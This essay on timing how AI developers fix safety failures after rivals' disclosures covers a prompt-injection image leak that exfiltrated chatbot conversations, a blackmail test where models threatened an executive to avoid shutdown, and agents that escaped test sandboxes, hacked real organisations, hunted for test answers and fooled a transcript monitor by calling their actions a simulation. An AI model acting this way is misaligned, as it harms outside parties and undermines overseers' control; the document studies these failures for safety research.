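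Information may leak between the groups. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information, and a company warned in March could pass the warning on within a week. The two groups would then improve together, and the study would find little effect even if the warning had worked well. The researcher could ask the first group to keep the warning secret, but that would suspend the kind of sharing the Forum exists to encourage.

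Checking placebo dates takes less work. The tester pretends that the disclosure happened on an earlier date and repeats the calculation, which should give an effect close to zero. With the unequal trends described above, a placebo date six months before the disclosure gives an effect of 10 points, which is a reason not to trust the later estimate of 25. Trying several placebo dates shows how large an effect the method tends to find when there is none.

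Both the placebo dates and the trends need test results from before the disclosure. A tester can sometimes get these afterwards. When a company keeps dated versions of its models available, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5, the tester can run a newly found attack on the old versions in an afternoon. But companies rarely keep old filters running, and an old model behind today's filter would look safer than it was.

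### The cost to users

These designs leave some developers, and their users, without a warning that the researcher could have given. The harm depends partly on what would have happened otherwise. If a researcher needs six weeks to write to six companies, sending the letters in random order delays nobody. Deliberately waiting two months does cause a delay, which would be hard to justify for a universal jailbreak that helps with biological weapons. Any study of this kind should have a rule for warning everyone at once if the attack appears in real use.

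Held-back attacks raise a problem that governments already face when they decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret for spying. Ablon, Herr and colleagues, in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, gave arguments for both choices. Disclosing flaws protects users only modestly if other people seldom find the same ones, but any chance that someone else will find them may be too much to accept.

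If a tester holds back 20 attacks for three months, RAND's rate implies a 16% chance that anyone else finds at least one of them. Harvard's rate for Chrome implies that others will find about two on average, and its Android rate about four. Both estimates leave out criminals who find a flaw and tell nobody. For simple jailbreaks, which are probably nearer the Android end, a long period of secrecy puts the public at real risk. The tester can limit this risk by holding back only attacks on less dangerous subjects and disclosing everything when the study ends. Held-back attacks can also leak to a company during testing, as private variants can.

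### Developers who credit a rival

A company's statement that it acted on a rival's disclosure is evidence that no outside test can supply. Anthropic made such a statement in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic says it began reviewing its own tests in response. It started the review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. It published its account on 30 July.

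The timing supports the company's explanation. The earliest incident dated from April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environments with it, had noticed that the machines were connected to the internet. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed either. The problem went undetected for about three months, then came to light within three days of a rival's disclosure. It would have been a remarkable coincidence if Anthropic had discovered it independently that week.

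Publicity may still have influenced Anthropic more than any technical detail. The two failures differed, since OpenAI's models escaped by exploiting an unknown software flaw, while Claude used a connection that somebody had left open by mistake. OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to look for failures of its own. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) gives the same order of events, but it relies on Anthropic's blog post, so it doesn't independently confirm the company's motive.

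Anthropic had reason to present its review as a voluntary response to a competitor's trouble, because that sounds better than a late discovery. But it also admitted serious mistakes that the affected organisations had not complained about, which makes its account more credible than a purely flattering one.

In this case, two days passed between the disclosure and a change in practice. No outsider had tested whether Anthropic's evaluations were now properly sealed off, so the case doesn't provide a lag to a measured improvement. It also doesn't show that any Claude model became safer. The repair concerned test environments, where a company can stop work in an afternoon, and fixing a jailbreak would probably take longer.

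Other accounts of influence are weaker evidence about rivals. FAR.AI says it prompted fixes at OpenAI and Google, but this is the finder's own account, and the repairs that Davies described followed his team's attacks on each company's own systems. *The Attacker Moves Second* had co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so people at all three companies knew its results before publication, but that doesn't show that any of the companies changed a product. A company's silence is also little evidence that a disclosure had no effect, because few companies would want to advertise that a competitor had found their weakness first. Developers could list the outside disclosures they had acted on, with dates, in the system cards they publish with new models.

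Anthropic's incidents also show how easily an observer could give a disclosure too much credit. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, while the newest, an internal research model, stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic warned against reading much into three uncontrolled incidents. But if a later Claude model stops reliably, someone comparing it with Opus 4.7 might conclude that Anthropic had trained this behaviour in response to OpenAI's disclosure in July. The research model had already stopped on its own in a run that Anthropic found in its records three days after that disclosure, too soon for anyone to have trained it to do so in response.

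## Three failures that can be dated across developers

A leak in chatbots that display images, a blackmail scenario and a series of break-ins by AI agents under test each affected several developers and can be dated from public records. The record is most complete for the image leak, because one researcher reported it to company after company and published the dates of their responses.

### Chatbots that leaked conversations through images

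Many chatbots automatically load any image that appears in an answer. If hostile instructions hidden in a document or web page control the answer, loading the image can leak part of the user's conversation to an outsider. Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, reported this flaw to Microsoft and OpenAI in April 2023. Roman Samoilenko found it in ChatGPT independently that spring, according to SecurityWeek's *Malicious GPT Can Phish Credentials, Exfiltrate Them to External Server*. Willison (2023) linked to Samoilenko's published description on 14 April, and from that day any developer could have read about the flaw and checked its own products.

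| Product | Developer told | First fix | Days from the report | Days from 14 April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 12 July 2023 | 26 July 2023 | 14 | 103 |
| Generative AI Studio (Google) | 30 August 2023 | By 19 October 2023 | At most 50 | At most 188 |
| Bing Chat (Microsoft) | 8 April 2023 | 15 June 2023 | 68 | 62 |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 9 April 2023 | By 21 December 2023, web version only | At most 256 | At most 251 |

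The dates for Claude come from Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*, and those for Google come from its *Google Cloud Vertex AI*. A researcher's records may not show exactly when a company fixed a problem. Google accepted Rehberger's report within 22 minutes and paid him a reward on 16 September, but he learned of the fix only when he asked about it on 19 October. Because Google may have finished earlier, the median time from report to fix for the four companies is between 41 and 59 days.

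OpenAI's change can be dated more precisely because Rehberger happened to be demonstrating the leak on a consenting volunteer at the time. Embrace The Red recorded that ChatGPT still leaked the conversation the day before the first mitigation appeared, and Willison wrote about the mitigation on 21 December. OpenAI, which had first marked the report "won't fix", took the longest of the four.

Anthropic was the fastest to fix the flaw after a direct report, but Claude was still leaking 89 days after Samoilenko's account became public. Google's studio was still leaking after 138 days. If either product launched after April, its users were exposed only from launch, but its developer had shipped a flaw that was already public. Both companies fixed the flaw within weeks of a report about their own product.

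This is weak evidence that a report about a company's own product prompts faster action than news of a rival's flaw. Rehberger's posts describe only products in which he found the flaw, so a developer that read the April account and changed its chatbot before he tested it would not appear in his records. The table therefore can't show that nobody learned from the publication.

The companies also stopped the leak in different ways. Claude began asking users to click before it showed an image. OpenAI added a check on whether an image was safe to load, which Willison found odd because OpenAI could have blocked outside images altogether. Microsoft stopped the Azure AI Playground page from turning the text into an image, according to Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground*. Rehberger considered both Anthropic's and OpenAI's fixes imperfect. If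 a fix means that no outside image loads without the user's consent, Anthropic fixed the leak in July 2023, but OpenAI's December measure did not.

By June 2024 Willison had also recorded the leak in Google Bard, Google NotebookLM, Amazon Q and GitHub Copilot Chat. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had closed the leak in Bing Chat a year earlier, but that fix didn't protect Copilot Chat. GitHub had fixed Copilot Chat by 16 June 2024, at most 429 days after the flaw became public.

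PromptArmor, a security firm, later found the same problem in another OpenAI product, the page where outside developers read the logs of applications they have built on OpenAI's models. The data escapes when the developer opens the log, so even an application that displays answers safely can leak. PromptArmor described the flaw as unpatched. A count of days for ChatGPT's web version would end with a repair in December 2023, but a count for all OpenAI's products would still have been running when PromptArmor wrote.

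By December 2025 Willison had reported another PromptArmor finding, in which a hostile web page made Google's coding tool Antigravity leak data. Whether that is a recurrence depends on how a tester defines the failure. Under a broad definition, "hostile text makes an AI product leak private data", Google had not fixed it. Under a narrow one, "an automatically loaded image leaks the conversation", a tester would have to establish that an image carried the data before counting this as a recurrence. The narrow failure is easier to date, but a company could get credit for fixing it while its products still leak by another route.

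In the same month, Willison quoted a warning that companies come to mistake the absence of a successful attack for robust security. This mistake may be why the flaw kept returning in new products, though none of the companies has said so.

Every documented fix changed the software that displays the answer, without retraining a model. A tester can also tell from very few attempts whether an image loads, so there is no need to estimate a success rate. The dates are therefore unusually clear, but the lags of two weeks to eight months probably understate how long developers take to fix failures in the model itself.

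### The blackmail test of June 2025

Anthropic's blackmail test provides a better starting measurement than the image leak because it measured the same failure on 16 models at about the same time. In one scenario, a model learns that a company executive is about to shut it down and that the executive is having an affair, which it can threaten to reveal. Nolan (2025) reported the results on 23 June in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*. VentureBeat reported blackmail rates of 65% to 96% for leading models from the major companies.

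| Date | Event | Use in measuring the lag |
|---|---|---|
| Before the June study | Anthropic reports the behaviour in its own Claude Opus 4 | Earliest public warning to rivals |
| By 23 June 2025 | Anthropic publishes results for 16 models from several developers | Starting rate for each model |
| June and early July 2025 | Anthropic and OpenAI run their own tests on each other's public models | Extra information for those two companies |

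The start date depends on what a rival needed to know. After the first report, a rival knew that Claude would blackmail someone in an artificial scenario, and could have run a similar test on its own model. After the June study, it knew its own model's rate. Counting from June is fairer to the rivals, and the choice of date makes little difference if the lag is a year.

The table has no end dates, so the lag can't be calculated from it. To measure the lag, a tester would have to run the same scenario on each developer's later models and record when the blackmail rate fell far enough to count as a fix. If the threshold were half the starting rate, a developer whose model began at 96% would need a later model below 48%, and one whose model began at 65% would need one below 32.5%. Anthropic's 2026 tests of newer Claude models, described below, can't be used for this because they cover reckless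 hacking. Reward hacking scores can't be used either, because a model may stop cheating on coding tasks and still blackmail an executive.

The exercise between Anthropic and OpenAI gives them a different starting position from other developers. Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's results had helped it learn about limitations in its own models, but it didn't date any resulting fix. Developers rarely credit a rival's tests in this way. Anthropic also said it was preparing its blackmail test materials for release to other developers and outside testers. That would make retests easier to compare but would also let any developer train a model on the exact scenario.

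A lower rate on a retest could come from evaluation awareness. Suppose a later model keeps Claude Opus 4's two rates, 55.1% when it took the situation to be real and 6.5% when it took it to be a test, but recognises tests more often. If the retest gives a rate of 20%, the share of runs in which the model recognised the test is

(55.1 − 20) / (55.1 − 6.5) = 72%

If a later model recognised every test, its blackmail rate would be 6.5%, which meets even the strict endpoint of a halving and a rate below 10%. On these assumptions, recognising tests could not by itself explain a rate of 2%. But a later model might behave better than Opus 4 whenever it suspects a test, and then it could still blackmail in situations it believes are real, even if its measured rate were zero.

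Publicity about the scenario adds to the problem. Opus 4 could only have guessed from the setting that the scenario was artificial. A model trained after June 2025 has probably read news coverage of it, including the view that blackmail was the wrong response, and might refuse because it knows which response is expected.

A tester could separate these explanations by writing a new scenario with a different company, threat and secret, and running it alongside the original. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that blackmailed in 79% of runs of the original, can serve as the fixed reference. If R1 blackmailed in 75% of runs of the new scenario, the two would be about equally hard. If a developer's newest model then blackmailed in 1% of runs of the original and 40% of runs of the new one, it would mostly have learned to avoid blackmail in the published scenario.

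In the June study, models also leaked sensitive defence blueprints and, in extreme scenarios, took actions that could lead to someone's death, according to VentureBeat. Training a model only to refuse blackmail might not change how often it does these things. A retest should report the rate of each behaviour separately, because the study made them all public on the same date.

### Agents that attacked real systems during tests in 2026

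OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability. The models were looking for the answers to the test. They ran without the filters OpenAI uses in its products, and one was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that there were roughly 700 agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI's own systems.

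The best starting date for rivals is 21 July, though a rival could have started earlier. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. Any developer running hacking tests could have taken that as a reason to check its records. OpenAI had reason to look even earlier. It found that the behaviour behind the breach had emerged more than two months before the breach, according to the security news site CyberScoop.

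| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacks outside systems during a test | Before |
| April | Earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic reports in July | Before |
| May | Google's incident | Before |
| 8–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Before |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | −5 |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models did it | 0 |
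| 23 July | Anthropic starts checking its records and halts its cyber evaluations | 2 |
| 24 July | Anthropic finds three incidents | 3 |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes them | 9 |
| 5 August | Meta confirms an incident | 15 |
| 31 August | Anthropic reports that it has resumed the tests under new rules | 41 |
| About 19 September | Google confirms its May incident | About 60 |
| 28 September | The UK's AI Security Institute publishes a test of GPT-6 Astra | 69 |

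These dates measure three different things: how soon a rival checked its own records, how soon it changed its practice, and whether its models later behaved better on someone else's test.

### How soon rivals checked their own records

Anthropic's check was fast but incomplete. Its first search used an AI agent to look through 141,006 test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic later said this search had missed a set of transcripts that included the January incident. Its staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

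Anthropic's lag in finding its own incidents was therefore three days for three of them and between 11 and 41 days for the other. The office of US Representative Casar wrote to the company that nothing in its response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That is a critic's interpretation, but the January incident had gone unnoticed for about six months when OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review.

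The dates for Meta and Google are much less informative. Meta confirmed its incident after the news site The Information had reported it, so the 15 days may reflect how quickly a journalist found the story. According to Tom's Guide, the model had exploited a weakness in an outside service and changed another company's internal systems. Meta may have known about this before 21 July or learned of it the day before it commented. Google may also have known about its incident earlier, since the incident was already two months old when OpenAI made its disclosure, so its 60 days are no more reliable. Both figures are upper limits on how long the companies took to find their incidents, and neither shows that OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search.

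Meta may instead have heard from Irregular, the contractor that ran both Meta's tests and those in which Anthropic found its incidents. Meta blamed its model's internet access on a misconfiguration by Irregular. On 27 July, nine days before Meta's confirmation, Anthropic told Irregular what it had found. If Irregular then warned its other clients, OpenAI's disclosure would have reached Meta through Anthropic and Irregular. The disclosure would still have affected Meta, but that would be weak evidence of how closely Meta follows its rivals.

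The shared contractor also reduces the number of independent cases. Anthropic's four incidents and Meta's one all involved environments that the same firm supplied and that should have had no internet connection. Counting them as five incidents at two developers makes the problem look more widespread than treating them as one supplier's repeated mistake. Google also traced its incident to a misconfigured test environment, according to Tom's Guide.

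OpenAI's agents had to break out of a sealed environment, whereas the other three companies' models used connections that somebody had left open. If the failure is defined as breaking out, Anthropic may have had nothing to fix, because its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a review of recent internal tests found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside systems, though models had used some misconfigurations. If the failure is defined as attacking real systems outside the scope of a test, all four companies had it. The second definition fits the harm better, and it is the one that lets us compare the dates above.

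### What developers and testers changed

Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations for at most 39 days, resuming them by 31 August. In the meantime it built a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment or use an unexpected internet connection, ends the task, and alerts a person. It also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation and paused some of the riskier training environments for several weeks.

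Outside testers who use Anthropic's unreleased models without the usual filters must now follow new rules. The environment should have no internet access by default, and the tester should check this before every evaluation. The prompt should state which systems the model may attack and phrase limits as instructions, because a claim such as "you do not have internet access" may be false. The tester should also confirm that the task can be solved. The January incident shows why. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software stopped it. It tried to give up seven more times and eventually broke into an outsider's system.

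One of these changes can be credited to a rival with some confidence. Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's disclosure showed it should strengthen the sealed environment itself. Anthropic would not have learned this from its own incidents, because its models had found an open connection. Other improvements began before the disclosure. In April Anthropic had started a company-wide security effort that moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It had also frozen changes to its training environments for about a month to repair the environments that rewarded cheating. Counting all the safeguards in place by 31 August as a response to OpenAI would date the start of this work more than three months too late.

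A change in practice can also fall short. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. But a separate monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the most worrying incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. This monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's written reasoning described everything as a simulation. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic said in its assessment that it was still working on a more robust version.

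The British government's AI Security Institute responded more slowly than Anthropic. Its *Incident Report* describes unsanctioned actions by AI agents during one of its own hacking tests. The technical paper, as quoted by Willison, dates them to 25–28 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. Across 122 attempts, the institute found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, some directed at real people and organisations. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no real harm.

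The institute had given the agents internet access on purpose, so this was not a misconfiguration. OpenAI explained that the prompt listed systems the agents must leave alone but didn't say how they could use the internet, which the institute considers a possible cause. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the unsanctioned actions, and the most serious case involved Mythos 5. On 1 October, 72 days after OpenAI's disclosure, the institute described security changes to its tests and the work that remained. It may have made some of those changes well before then.

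### Whether later models behave better

In the most direct independent comparison so far, UK AISI reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's previous models. A supply-chain attack plants harmful code in software that other people install. The new model did worse 69 days after the Hugging Face breach became public, although OpenAI knew more about that breach than any rival did.

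OpenAI, however, reported that in its alignment evaluations Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both findings can be true, because a model can break fewer rules in general and still attempt one kind of attack more often. The institute has no product to sell, which is a reason to trust its finding more, but it measured a narrower behaviour.

OpenAI has also had to explain how closely its tests resemble Astra's training. According to the change log of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), revised on 9 September, OpenAI clarified which evaluations it constructed after training and how one of them relates to training and to the Hugging Face incident. The company also cautions that not observing failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Outsiders timing OpenAI's improvement would do better to use a test that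 OpenAI didn't write.

Among the rivals, Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on its later models, all from its own simulations. In one, a model could finish its task only by going beyond the permitted targets. Anthropic counted how often the model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into another organisation's system or planting a malicious package. In another, Anthropic measured models' attempts to get out of a sealed environment during ordinary coding and data work.

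| Claude model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sealed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Whether Claude improved in the hacking exercise depends on which model is the baseline. The rate more than halved from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, so a tester who defined a repair as a halving of the rate would record one. But Mythos 5 is an outlier, and both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did worse than Opus 4.7, the model that had knowingly attacked a real company. If each figure comes from 150 runs, the gaps between Opus 4.7 and the two newer models are about twice their standard error, so chance could explain part of them. The second exercise shows a much clearer improvement across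 generations.

Anthropic doesn't attribute the improvement to OpenAI's disclosure. It singled out biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and measured it in a dozen simulated scenarios on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. Mean scores were between about 4.5 and 5.9 for most older models, about 4 for Mythos 5, and below 2 for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had not been tracking this behaviour closely before the incidents, so it described the fall as a by-product of independent changes in training. A tester looking only at the dates might have concluded that OpenAI's disclosure led to the improvement within a few weeks.

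These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because an automated tester was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every run in which Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful, it had first correctly stated that its surroundings were simulated. Nobody can tell from these runs alone how often the models would act the same way on the real internet.

Anthropic also built a simplified copy of OpenAI's incident. None of the eight Claude models it tested, including those released before the real attack, attacked the simulated Hugging Face, so there is no lag to measure for that failure. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack carried out the attack in 38% of runs, so the scenario could at least detect a badly trained model.

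The most hopeful sign in Anthropic's July account, a research model that stopped when it identified its target as real, was probably luck. When Anthropic restarted the model from that moment many times, it stopped in only about 5.5% of replays. Mythos 5.1 stopped in about 14%, and most of the other models never did. One good decision by a rival's model is therefore poor evidence of a fix, just as one failed jailbreak is.

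Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents, initially for eight weeks. On 23 October, the AI Security Institute published its own analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted an unsanctioned supply-chain attack. Investigations like these can explain a past failure, but to time a rival's improvement, an outside tester would need to run the same exercise on the models each company offered in July and on their successors, with the filters in the same state both times.
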